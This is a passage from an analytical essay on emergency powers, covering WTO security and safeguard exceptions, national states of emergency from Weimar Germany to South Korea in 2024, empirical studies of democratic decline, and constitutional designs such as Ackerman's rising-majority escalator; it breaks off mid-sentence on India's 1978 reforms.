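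Rosendorff and Milner's evidence fits the model but doesn't test it. Governments invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules on dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which carried a lower penalty, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. They also avoided Article XIX by pressing exporters into "voluntary" limits on sales. But Article XIX required the strongest proof of injury, so its higher penalty may not be the only reason for the difference. When governments created the WTO, they banned the voluntary limits and barred retaliation during the first three years of an Article XIX measure, to encourage countries to use Article XIX again.

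Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw but not temporarily suspend its obligations. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another likely reason is that a year of higher tariffs is easy to reverse, while a year of unrestricted weapons building may not be.

### Seven decades of restraint

According to the Cato Institute, members for more than seven decades invoked the security exceptions in Article XXI only for narrow purposes and in exceptional circumstances. But the model predicts that governments would have used the article constantly if it is self-judging and requires no payment.

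In 1975 Sweden limited imports of leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots, arguing that it would need its own shoemakers in a war. In 1985 the United States imposed an embargo on Nicaragua, and the GATT panel that heard Nicaragua's complaint had no authority to examine the US claim that its security was at stake.

The most likely explanation for the restraint is that using Article XXI carried a risk not written into the treaty. A government that called shoes a security matter gave every other government an excuse to restrict that country's exports in the same way. This risk deters governments only while they expect others to show restraint. Once several large countries stretch the clause, one more country gains little by holding back.

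The drafters had seen the danger. In July 1947 the Dutch delegate called the clause "possibly a very big loophole". He said his country might claim an emergency because some peace treaties were still unsigned, and then protect its farmers. The American delegate, whose government had proposed the text, replied that a general exception for security measures "would permit anything under the sun". The three headings were meant to prevent that. The Americans had in mind an "emergency" like their own situation in the two years before they entered the Second World War.

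### Russia's transit restrictions, 2019

In 2016 Russia banned many Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road or rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and made the remaining freight enter through Belarus. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia replied that because it had invoked Article XXI, no panel could examine what it had done. The United States took no side on the restrictions but agreed that the panel could make no findings.

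The WTO panel rejected that argument in April 2019. It reasoned that the three headings limit a member's discretion, which they couldn't do if the member alone decided whether they applied. A war or an emergency in international relations is a fact that others can establish. The panel defined such an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, which excludes ordinary political and economic disputes.

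Members kept wide discretion to define their essential interests and decide how to protect them. But they must act in good faith, and their measures must be at least a plausible way to protect those interests.

Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. The panel considered responsibility for the situation irrelevant. A state that starts a conflict can therefore claim the exception, just as a South Korean president could provoke a conflict to meet the condition in Article 77.

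### American steel tariffs, 2018 to 2023

In 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. It used a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security, not the emergency law behind the tariffs of 2025. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the 2018 tariffs. According to the IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022), the United States maintained that the matter was not open to review, but it also cited worldwide excess steelmaking capacity as the emergency.

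The United States lost all four cases in December 2022. In the case brought by China, the WTO (2022) panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". This seems right, because excess capacity is an economic problem and Norway and Turkey are American military allies.

A spokesperson for the U.S. trade representative said in USTR (2022) that the government "strongly rejects" the rulings and that the WTO had no authority to second-guess it. In its appeal against Norway's victory, the United States (2023) again called national security a political matter that WTO judges could not review. There were no judges to hear the appeal because the United States had been blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and a panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is waiting to be heard. In 2026 the United States blocked the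 selection process for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

China had meanwhile retaliated with its own tariffs. It argued that the American tariffs were really Article XIX measures, which would have given it a right to respond. China had won its case against the American tariffs, but CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* reports that a panel ruled against its retaliation in August 2023.

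India made a similar argument in May 2025. It told the WTO that the American metal tariffs were "in essence, safeguard measures", the usual name for protection under Article XIX, and reserved the right to retaliate by an equivalent amount (notice quoted by Third World Network). The United States answered that it had imposed the tariffs for national security, so India had no basis for its proposal to retaliate, according to The Week's *Duty imposed on steel aluminium not safeguard measures* (2025). A government that calls its tariffs a security measure can protect an industry without accepting its trading partners' right to retaliate under Article XIX.

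### The American proposals of 2025 and 2026

In a December 2025 reform paper, the United States (2025) argued that judgments about essential security are "subjective assessments that only a Member may make". The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), published the following March, asks members to adopt this reading as a binding interpretation. Each member would decide for itself whether there was an emergency and whether its action was necessary, and a panel would only "note the invocation".

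WTO rules require three-quarters of the members, or 125 of the 166, to approve such an interpretation. The ministerial conference that month produced relatively little, according to Policy Interns (2026). A later meeting of the WTO's General Council also ended without concrete decisions on reform (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). The panels' reading of Article XXI therefore still stands, but the United States does not accept it and can prevent any ruling against itself from taking effect.

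Both American papers also object to another kind of self-judging, in which WTO members may declare themselves "developing" and claim easier terms. The United States wants objective criteria because rich countries have abused this. It defends treating security differently by saying that development can be measured and security cannot. That argument is fair when the question is what a country's essential interests are, but much less convincing when the question is whether there is a war or an international emergency, which outsiders can usually tell.

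### Should a state judge its own emergency?

The practical argument for self-judging clauses is that powerful states will not sign a treaty, or will not stay in it, without them. No government wants trade lawyers to decide what its defence requires, particularly when the evidence is secret. The United States also argues that litigation is futile, since no member would withdraw a measure it considers necessary for its security. Its own conduct after 2022 supports this claim. A court may also lose authority in ordinary cases if it keeps issuing rulings that a major power ignores.

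But the history does not show that states insist on complete freedom. In 1947 the American delegate described the clause as limited and told Australia that the treaty's dispute procedures would cover it. Perhaps governments were willing to sign because the wording was vague enough for each to read it as it preferred, and they did not require a clause that ruled out review.

The argument against letting each state judge its own emergency is that almost anything can be relabelled as security. Sweden cited security to restrict imports of boots, and the United States cited it to restrict imports of steel from its allies. If members accept every such claim, a government never needs Article XIX, and its promise to keep tariffs low binds it only as long as it chooses. Its partners then have little reason to make concessions in return.

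One compromise lets a state judge its own emergency but allows the countries it harms to respond. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed that panels should not review security claims, but that a country hurt by a security measure could still seek "rebalancing". That country would not have to prove a breach, only that it had lost benefits it was entitled to expect, and it could then withdraw concessions of similar value. The American delegate took a similar view in 1947, when he thought an affected member could "seek redress of some kind". The IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports the idea, which the security section of its proposal does not mention.

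Rebalancing would restore the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner think an escape clause needs. It would also spare judges from ruling on another country's defence. Someone would still have to calculate the loss, though, and a small country that raises tariffs against the United States may hurt itself more than it hurts the Americans. That imbalance does not arise in Rosendorff and Milner's model, which assumes two identical countries. Rebalancing also works only where compensation can make up for the harm, which drafters of an AI settlement could not assume.

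Scholars disagree about how much a court helps. Alan Sykes, in Freedom Frequency's *Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System*, thinks the old GATT, which relied more on flexibility and diplomacy, now looks more robust than the WTO. Arato (2026), in *The Institutions of Exceptions*, credits the WTO's institutions, including its central court system, with making exceptions clauses workable. The history of Article XXI partly supports both views. Governments used it sparingly under the GATT, when nobody could enforce a limit, but WTO panels were the first to explain what the limit was.

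### Derogation under human rights treaties

Unlike Article XXI, human rights treaties require a state that derogates to give notice and do no more than the situation strictly requires. The European Convention on Human Rights also has a court that can review both the emergency and the measures. The judges usually defer to governments on whether an emergency exists but examine the measures more closely.

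Independent review matters more for domestic emergency powers than for trade restrictions, because other governments have little reason to retaliate. Tariffs cost foreign exporters money, so their governments respond in kind. But when a country jails its own citizens without trial, other governments lose almost nothing and would gain nothing by jailing their own citizens in response.

Review can still fail to restrain a determined government. After the Greek military coup of 1967, the European Commission of Human Rights concluded that no emergency had threatened the life of the nation. Greece left the Council of Europe in December 1969 and returned only after the regime fell in 1974. The finding did not free any prisoners at the time, but the colonels could no longer credibly claim that their rule was a lawful derogation.

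States find a duty to give notice much easier to accept than review, but they neglect it unless neglect has consequences. By late 2025, 113 WTO members had failed to submit that year's required report on their subsidies. The American paper of March 2026 proposes treating unreported measures worse than reported ones, once the country has had a chance to correct the omission. It does not apply this idea to security measures. If it did, a government could still judge its own emergency, but it would lose the exception if it failed to tell the other members what it was doing.

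## What the cases share, and what data from many countries show

Within a country, unlike between states, some other body can usually end an emergency. Among the nine national cases below, that happened once.

| Emergency | Who declared it | Who else could end it | Expiry rule | Did the government obstruct the checking body? | Permanent rules changed? | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
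| Germany, 1923 | President | Reichstag majority | None | No, though the president could dissolve it | No | Government ended it after five months |
| Germany, 1933 | President, for the cabinet | Reichstag majority | None | Yes, by arrests and exclusions | Yes, Enabling Act | Defeat in war, 1945 |
| Philippines, 1972 | President | Congress had no such power | None | Yes, Congress never reconvened | Yes, new constitution | Marcos lifted it, 1981 |
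| Philippines, 2017 | President | Congress or Supreme Court | 60 days, then by vote | No | No | Lapsed, end of 2019 |
| United States, 2019 | President | In effect, two-thirds of each house | One year, renewable by the president | Yes, by veto | No | Next president ended it, 2021 |
| Turkey, 2016 | Cabinet, with parliament's approval | Parliament | Three months, then by vote | Partly, by arresting judges and opposition leaders | Yes, presidential system | Lapsed, July 2018 |
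| Hungary, 2020–2026 | Cabinet | Parliament | None at first, later up to 180 days | No, its own bloc held two-thirds | Yes, a new ground for emergencies | New government let it lapse |
| El Salvador, 2022 | Assembly, at the president's request | Assembly | 30 days, then by vote | Its allies had replaced the top judges in 2021 | Yes, unlimited re-election | Still in force |
| South Korea, 2024 | President | Assembly majority | None | It tried, with troops | No | Assembly voted it down overnight |

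In these cases, South Korea's National Assembly was the only body outside the executive to end an emergency. Ebert, Marcos, Duterte and Erdoğan ended theirs by choice. In the United States and Hungary, the emergencies ended only after voters replaced the government.

Expiry rules alone don't separate the good outcomes from the bad, since South Korea's clause had no expiry rule and El Salvador's has the shortest term in the table. It mattered more whether the government's opponents had enough seats in the legislature and could get into the chamber.

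Permanent rules changed in five of the nine cases, and each time the government already controlled the legislature or had disabled it. Duterte's allies also controlled Congress, but his is the one such case in which the constitution stayed as it was. *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem", in which constitutions regulate how emergencies start but pay too little attention to how they end. Most of the cases in the table fit that description. The Philippine clause of 1987 regulates both, but martial law still lasted 31 months.

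Most of these cases are in the table because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often emergencies go wrong. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* has the same limitation. It studies South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all once stable democracies that later declined, and concludes that emergency measures helped weaken institutions in each. Estimating the risk also requires data from countries where nothing went wrong.

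### Democratic decline under emergencies

In the best-known estimate, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, based on data from 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016.

Lührmann and Rooney measure democratic erosion using ratings that the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Gothenburg collects from more than 3,000 country experts. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they write that the ratings show 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They matched these cases with two lists of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

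An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), put the increase at 59 percent. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. The 2019 version also reports that 86 percent of the democracies that declined substantially during an emergency later collapsed. It gives no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so it doesn't show whether the emergency made collapse more likely.

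The 75 percent increase applies to a small yearly risk. Fifty-four declines in 60 countries over 43 years is roughly 2 percent a year for each country, or somewhat more, since many of these countries were democracies for only part of the period. If the risk in an ordinary year is 2 percent, the risk in an emergency year is 3.5 percent, and about 96 in 100 democracies would get through that year without a serious decline beginning. The difference grows if the emergency is renewed year after year. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 2 percent adds up to about 18 percent, and a yearly risk of 3.5 percent to about 30 percent.

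### Lawful and unlawful emergencies

A government can also break the emergency rules without bringing down the constitution. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classified 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, violated the constitution while it lasted, or extended it past the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

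Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve the declaration than in one-chamber systems. This is their most surprising result, because requiring a second approval ought to make abuse harder. Among the same 97, unlawful emergencies were also more common in recessions and where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

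One likely explanation is that an extra approval requirement gives a government one more rule to break. Declaring an emergency without asking the senate is unlawful only where the senate's consent is required, so abolishing the requirement would reduce the number of unlawful emergencies without improving anyone's conduct. A government may also be more tempted to bypass a second chamber it expects to be hostile. The result rests on only 97 emergencies, so it is a poor reason to give up second chambers, but it does suggest that adding an approval step achieves little unless someone can enforce it.

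The 13 percent also measures illegality rather than harm. In 2018, Trump renewed an Iran emergency after the deadline, which was a legal defect but had little practical effect. Hungary, by contrast, followed the required procedure for every renewal.

### Emergency powers and natural disasters

Natural disasters allow a cleaner comparison than coups or riots, because no government causes an earthquake in order to declare an emergency. To compare constitutions, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, use an index with six components:

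- who may declare an emergency
- who must approve it
- how many grounds the constitution lists
- whether the executive may dissolve parliament
- whether it may suspend basic rights
- whether it may seize property and censor the media

Each of the six components runs from 0 to 1, and a higher number is better for the executive. The overall score is their average. The first three components measure how easy an emergency is to declare, and the last three measure the powers it brings.

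The two halves need separate scores because a combined score can be the same for very different constitutions. A president who can declare an emergency alone on any ground but gains no powers from it would score (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 = 0.5. A president who gains every power but can hardly ever declare an emergency would also score 0.5.

The index also counts grounds and treats a short list as strict, so Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution would probably look strict on that component, even though its single ground covered almost anything. None of the six components records how long an emergency may last or who can end it, so findings based on the index provide almost no evidence about expiry dates.

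Bjørnskov and Voigt's disaster study compared death tolls in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the type of disaster and the number of people affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, although such powers are supposed to reduce deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference.

They also report that basic human rights suffer more after a disaster when an emergency is easier to declare, and that the harm grows with the size of the disaster. This finding is less secure than the one about deaths, because their detailed estimates link violations of people's physical safety more clearly to the extra powers than to ease of declaration.

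A bigger difficulty is that the results were much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using emergency powers caused the deaths, the deaths should be concentrated where governments used them. Bjørnskov and Voigt infer that the written provisions affect how governments behave even when no emergency is declared. It is at least as plausible that countries with sweeping emergency clauses also tend to have worse governments, in ways the study could not measure.

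Removing the clause may not help either. In other work that Bjørnskov and Voigt summarise, countries without constitutional emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than countries with them, usually under ordinary statutes.

### The pandemic as a test

In early 2020 nearly every government faced the same threat, Covid-19, and about half declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt followed up to 158 countries day by day until each one declared an emergency or the study ended in May. Governments were much more likely to declare one where doing so would give them more powers. The number of hospital beds made no clear difference, although many governments said they were protecting hospitals.

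Bjørnskov and Voigt's estimates show that governments were also more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose, which contradicts their conclusion that "the severity of the epidemic is irrelevant". Self-interest and public health both seem to have mattered. Imitation also seems to have mattered. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren 2020) found across 180 countries that governments followed their regional neighbours, and that pandemic preparedness explained less.

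Some governments did not need to declare anything. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without a state of emergency, and India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament. Bjørnskov and Voigt give the share of democracies that declared an emergency, sorted by the powers available:

| | Few extra powers in an emergency | Many extra powers in an emergency |
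| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak ordinary decree powers | 79% | 79% |
| Strong ordinary decree powers | 41% | 60% |

Democratic governments that could already rule by decree declared emergencies less often. In the top row, though, the extra powers made no difference, which doesn't fit well with the claim that governments were seeking power. The table also shows a problem with every study that counts declarations, since India in 2020 would count as a country without an emergency.

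In a record of 132 arrests, reporting bans and similar events, governments that declared an emergency were no more likely to act against journalists than those that did not. The wording of a constitution's emergency clause may still have mattered in autocracies. Among autocracies whose constitutions offered few emergency powers, 16 percent arrested journalists, compared with 52 percent of those whose constitutions offered many.

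In April 2020, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz 2020) judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic and another 34 at medium risk. The general collapse many feared did not follow. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, later assessments found that the pandemic caused no additional move toward autocracy in 2020 and had only a limited effect on the global decline in 2021. Because so many governments had declared emergencies, this is probably the best evidence that most emergencies end without a change of regime.

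Other measures look worse. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* cites the Economist Intelligence Unit's global democracy score, which fell from 5.37 to 5.28 in 2021, the lowest since the index began in 2006. The measures may disagree partly because lockdowns directly restricted civil liberties, so a score that includes civil liberties would fall even where no leader was trying to keep power. Many of the studies surveyed in *COVID-19 and democracy* found that the pandemic worsened an existing democratic decline, including in Hungary and El Salvador, while others found no such effect in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

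*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, the reverse of the pattern in the 853 other declarations. Stronger rule of law also raised the risk of an unlawful emergency. Yet one of the studies in the pandemic survey found that stronger rule of law lowered the risk of democratic decline.

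Both results can be true. A country with strong courts has more rules that bind the government and more people willing to say when it has broken one, so a ruling that a lockdown was unlawful may be a sign that the constitution is working.

### Cause or symptom

Lührmann and Rooney's first title compared emergencies to a fever, which can be both a symptom of an illness and a danger in itself. The two are hard to tell apart because leaders who want to escape their limits may declare more emergencies than other leaders do. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 20 of 100 democracies have leaders bent on taking power, that half of those 20 decline, that 5 percent of the other 80 do, and that declaring an emergency doesn't change any country's chances.

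| | Declare an emergency | Of these, decline | Do not declare | Of these, decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 leaders bent on power | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 80 other leaders | 20 | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| All 100 | 30 | 6 (20%) | 70 | 8 (11.4%) |

In this example, decline is 75 percent more likely in the countries that declare emergencies, the same as the published figure, even though the emergencies have no effect. Controlling for wealth and inequality would not fix this, because neither reveals what a leader intends. Real emergencies may still cause harm, but the 75 percent figure alone can't show whether the decline comes from the emergencies or from the leaders who declare them.

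Severe crises create a similar problem. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries that declared a state of emergency after a terrorist attack were more likely to suffer further attacks. The emergency may have provoked those attacks, but governments are also more likely to declare an emergency when they have good reason to expect another attack.

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compares types of emergency in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. So a declaration alone is not enough to damage a democracy. Political unrest may do some of the damage directly, or it may give leaders a reason to use emergency powers against opponents, which a natural disaster rarely does. Peltz's comparison cannot separate these explanations.

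*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* is the most ambitious attempt to isolate cause. It covers democracies since 1816 and draws on 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments. It uses a constitution's specificity as an instrumental variable, because specificity helps predict how strong the emergency powers are and should affect conflict only through them. By this test, stronger powers gave leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict, as prosecutors say Yoon tried to do with drones over Pyongyang.

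The method works only if detailed constitutions affect conflict solely through their emergency powers. This is a strong assumption, since countries that write detailed constitutions may differ in many other ways. The study also measures conflict abroad, so even a sound result would not show how emergency powers affect democracy at home.

The individual cases help show leaders' intentions, which the statistics cannot measure. Marcos planned martial law months ahead, so he belongs in the top row of the made-up example. But intention was not enough without the powers that martial law gave him. Yoon had similar intentions and failed, while Bukele could abolish term limits without using his emergency powers.

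Leaders' ambitions probably explain part of the 75 percent, but nobody knows how much. For someone drafting a clause, it matters more whether the clause improves an ambitious leader's chances. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where the emergency provisions were designed in certain ways. Countries with strong courts and oppositions are also safer for other reasons, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. Of the three factors, drafters have the most direct control over the design of the provisions.

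## Designs meant to prevent abuse: rising majorities, expiry dates and divided authority

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) drew up a full set of emergency rules in *The Emergency Constitution*. He expected more attacks, each followed by panic and another round of repressive laws. His rules would let a government act visibly for a few months to reassure the public, then make it harder and harder for the government to keep its emergency powers.

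### Ackerman's rising majorities

The main device is a supermajority escalator, a rule that requires a larger majority for each renewal:

| Stage | Who must agree | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | The executive alone | One week, or two if the legislature is not in session |
| First vote | More than half | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60 percent | Two months |
| Third vote | 70 percent | Two months |
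| Every later vote | 80 percent | Two months each |

Ackerman thinks the rising majorities would affect behavior from the start. A legislator who fears looking weak can vote yes twice to show loyalty and then vote no. A president who will need opposition votes in a few months has a reason to use the powers mildly now. If an emergency lapses, the majority needed for a new one falls on the same timetable as it rose, so a government cannot lose a vote that requires 80 percent and declare a new emergency the next day with 50.

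A government that needs opposition votes also has more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party would pick one. The committees would report before every renewal, in secret session if necessary, and an opposition-led inquiry would publish its findings within a year of the emergency's end.

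Under Ackerman's proposal, only an actual attack that killed many civilians could justify a declaration of emergency. Security services always describe threats as serious and keep the evidence secret, so outsiders could not check a claim that an attack was coming. Some people suggested that he set a fixed threshold, such as a thousand deaths, but he preferred to leave the number to political judgment.

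The police could detain suspects for 45 days without the usual evidence. The state would later compensate the innocent people it had held. Congress paid as much as $7.6 million to survivors of people killed on 11 September, whereas Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War waited almost half a century for very small sums. Ackerman would also forbid censorship during an emergency, along with any change to the basic laws on the legislature, the courts and the executive.

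### The escalator on real seat counts

The governing bloc held about 58 percent of the seats in Turkey, 68 percent in Hungary and 95 percent in El Salvador. The table applies Ackerman's thresholds to each bloc, assuming that the first vote authorizes two months of emergency powers and that nobody outside the bloc votes yes.

| | Turkey, 2016 | Hungary, 2022 | El Salvador, since 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
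| Seats of the governing bloc | 317 of 550 | 135 of 199 | 57 of 60 |
| Votes needed for a majority | 276 | 100 | 31 |
| Votes needed for 60 percent | 330 | 120 | 36 |
| Votes needed for 70 percent | 385 | 140 | 42 |
| Votes needed for 80 percent | 440 | 160 | 48 |
| When the bloc loses | After about two months | After about four months | Never |

In Turkey, under the escalator, Erdoğan's party would have fallen 13 votes short on its own at the second vote, in late September 2016. With the support of all 40 nationalist members, it would have won that vote but lost the next one, in late November. That would have been too late for the leaders of the main Kurdish party, whom the police arrested in early November. But the emergency would have ended more than four months before the referendum of April 2017, so governors could not have used it to restrict the campaign.

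In Hungary, Orbán's bloc would have been five votes short of 70 percent in the autumn of 2022. A small far-right party held six seats, so a deal with it could have carried that vote, though not the next. But Orbán could also have removed the rising-majority requirement by amending the constitution, which took 133 votes when he had 135. Requiring majorities larger than the one needed for an amendment therefore gives little protection unless the drafters also block such amendments. Poland and Romania forbid constitutional amendments during an emergency. A similar ban in Hungary would at least have forced Orbán to let the emergency lapse first.

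El Salvador shows where the device fails. Ackerman thought modern societies too divided to sustain 80 percent support for long, but since the 2024 election Bukele's bloc has cleared that threshold with nine votes to spare. When the emergency began in March 2022, 67 of the assembly's 84 members voted for it. That was 79.8 percent, one vote short of the highest step, and a popular government could probably have found one more.

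It also matters whether the percentages refer to all members or only to those who vote. In December 2017 the Philippine Congress extended martial law in Mindanao by 240 votes to 27, which was 90 percent of the votes cast but only about 75 percent of the seats. Ackerman's timetable would already have required 80 percent, so the extension would have passed if the rule counted only votes cast and failed if it counted all members. Counting all members protects better against a government that keeps its opponents away from the vote.

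### The objections of Tribe and Gudridge

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge (2004) thought Ackerman had chosen the wrong kind of power. Much of the work that prevents attacks is dull and continuous, such as translating intercepted messages and comparing files. It needs modest powers all the time, whereas a short emergency with sweeping powers is "broad where it needs to be narrow". This is a good argument against using emergency powers for intelligence work, but a weaker one against using them for a curfew or a cordon around a reservoir, which nobody wants permanently.

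They also expected politicians to use the label if it was available. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would dare tell the families that it was not an emergency. If a serious attack happened once every five years and each led to six months of emergency rule, a country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

Tribe and Gudridge's most interesting objection is that the escalator's repeated votes might draw doubters into the majority, so that support would rise along with the threshold. Research on group decisions, much of it by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, suggests that people who mostly agree can push one another towards more extreme positions.

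Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, replied that Sunstein's evidence came from juries, whose members are new to such decisions, while politicians deal with competing interests every day. He also doubted that voters would let renewals become routine, because released detainees and their families would be angry. Support for martial law in the Philippine Congress declined slowly, which fits his view, but El Salvador's voters rewarded their government despite mass arrests.

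Tribe and Gudridge also pointed out that Ackerman had left the powers largely undefined. A legislature could list them in advance, but some would not fit the crisis, and if it waited, it would be choosing them in the worst days of the panic. Ackerman's reply made a start on this problem, but didn't solve it, by sorting some of the examples. He would allow curfews and special border controls, always forbid official disinformation, and treat new surveillance as a hard case.

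Ackerman relies on judges to stop torture and to order releases once an emergency has lapsed. In the last objection, Tribe and Gudridge asked what judges would use to decide the difficult cases if ordinary constitutional law is set aside. Ackerman answered that courts tend to give way during a crisis anyway, and that the precedents they set then can outlast it. He argued that a clear end date would let them return to normal standards within months.

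He worried that a frightened majority might repeal the escalator or pass a separate law that went around it. For the United States he proposed an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could change by an ordinary vote.

### When a minority can block a needed renewal

At the 80 percent step, 21 of 100 senators can end an emergency that the other 79 think necessary. They can also demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes.

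Ackerman comes closest to answering this when he compares his proposal with Poland's rule. The Polish president can declare an emergency for 90 days and extend it once, for 60 days, with parliament's approval. The emergency must then end, even if the danger continues. Ackerman thinks a government still facing real danger would be tempted to break such a rule. He considers his escalator of rising majorities more realistic because an overwhelming majority can always extend the emergency, and he expects that majority to exist if attacks continue.

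The escalator works reasonably well for occasional terrorism, which is what Ackerman had in mind. He left open whether it suits a war, and there are good reasons for caution. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion, 300 members of Ukraine's parliament voted for martial law. The parliament has 450 seats, some of them empty since Russia seized the territory they represent. A rule requiring 70 percent of all seats, or 315 votes, would have blocked martial law. Ackerman would have required only a majority that day, but 360 votes within about six months. Counting every seat protects members whom the government has locked out, but it also counts vacant seats as votes against.

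His rule on new declarations has a related flaw. If an emergency lapses at the 80 percent step and terrorists strike again a month later, the new emergency still needs 80 percent. An exception for new attacks would help, though someone would then have to decide which attacks are new.

### South Africa's two-step rule

Since the 1990s, South Africa has required rising majorities to extend a state of emergency. Apartheid governments had ruled for years under states of emergency, and section 37 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* was written in response. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of all the Assembly's members, and later ones need 60 percent of them. Each extension lasts up to three months and must follow a public debate.

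Courts can rule on the declaration, on each extension and on anything done under them. The state must publish a detainee's name and place of detention within five days, and a court must review the detention within ten. Parliament cannot grant officials immunity for unlawful acts, either in advance or afterwards.

Ackerman called section 37 a breakthrough but thought one increase in the required majority was too few. When he wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. It won only 159 seats in 2024, so under the same text it now needs partners to pass even the first extension.

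For Covid-19, the government relied on the Disaster Management Act of 2002 instead of section 37. Under the Act, a minister can declare a state of disaster for three months and then extend it by notice, one month at a time, without a vote. The government used it to confine people to their homes, close schools and, for a time, ban the sale of cooked food. The state of disaster lasted just over two years.

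An opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, argued that this was in effect a state of emergency. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), the Constitutional Court disagreed by six judges to three. The majority reasoned that a state of emergency allows the government to set constitutional rights aside, while disaster regulations can only limit them, subject to the usual review by courts. It also thought a court should not give parliament a veto that parliament had not given itself. The minority would have let the National Assembly annul the regulations.

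The majority had a point, because choosing the weaker powers kept more of the bill of rights in force. But a person confined at home may not notice much difference. The ruling also came almost six years after the lockdown began. Ackerman had warned that nobody would use a strict emergency law if other laws gave the president similar powers on easier terms, so he wanted the new law to repeal those alternatives.

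### West Germany's rules of 1968

The western Allies kept emergency powers in West Germany until the country adopted detailed emergency rules in 1968. Those rules divide authority more thoroughly than Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution did. In the gravest case, an armed attack or the immediate threat of one, the government asks for a "state of defence". The Bundestag, the elected chamber, must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must also consent.

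If the Bundestag cannot assemble in time, a standby committee can declare the state of defence and pass laws. Two-thirds of its members come from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength, and one-third from the Bundesrat. Ministers cannot sit on it. The committee cannot amend the constitution, and its laws lapse no later than six months after the emergency ends. No one may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, which rules out the step Hindenburg took in 1930 when he dissolved the Reichstag.

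The Constitutional Court keeps its full role. The standby committee can change the law governing the court only if the court agrees that the change is necessary for the court to keep working.

The weakest part of the German design is how a state of defence ends. Parliament must end it when its conditions no longer hold, and a simple majority of the Bundestag can do so with the Bundesrat's consent, but there is no deadline for a vote. Parliamentary terms that would expire during the emergency are extended until six months after it ends, so a majority that fears an election benefits from keeping the emergency in force. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these rules are untested.

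### India, 1975 and 1978

On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral wrongdoing and annulled her election to parliament. The Supreme Court let her stay in office for the time being but restricted her rights as a member. On the night of 25 June she had the president sign a declaration of emergency over "internal disturbance", and most of her cabinet learned of it the next morning.

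The police arrested opposition leaders that night, and the government detained more than 100,000 people over the following months. It also censored the press. Parliament approved the emergency, barred courts from reviewing it and postponed the election due in 1976. In April of that year the Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not challenge even an unlawful detention. Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The emergency had lasted 21 months.

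In 1978 the new parliament rewrote the emergency clause:

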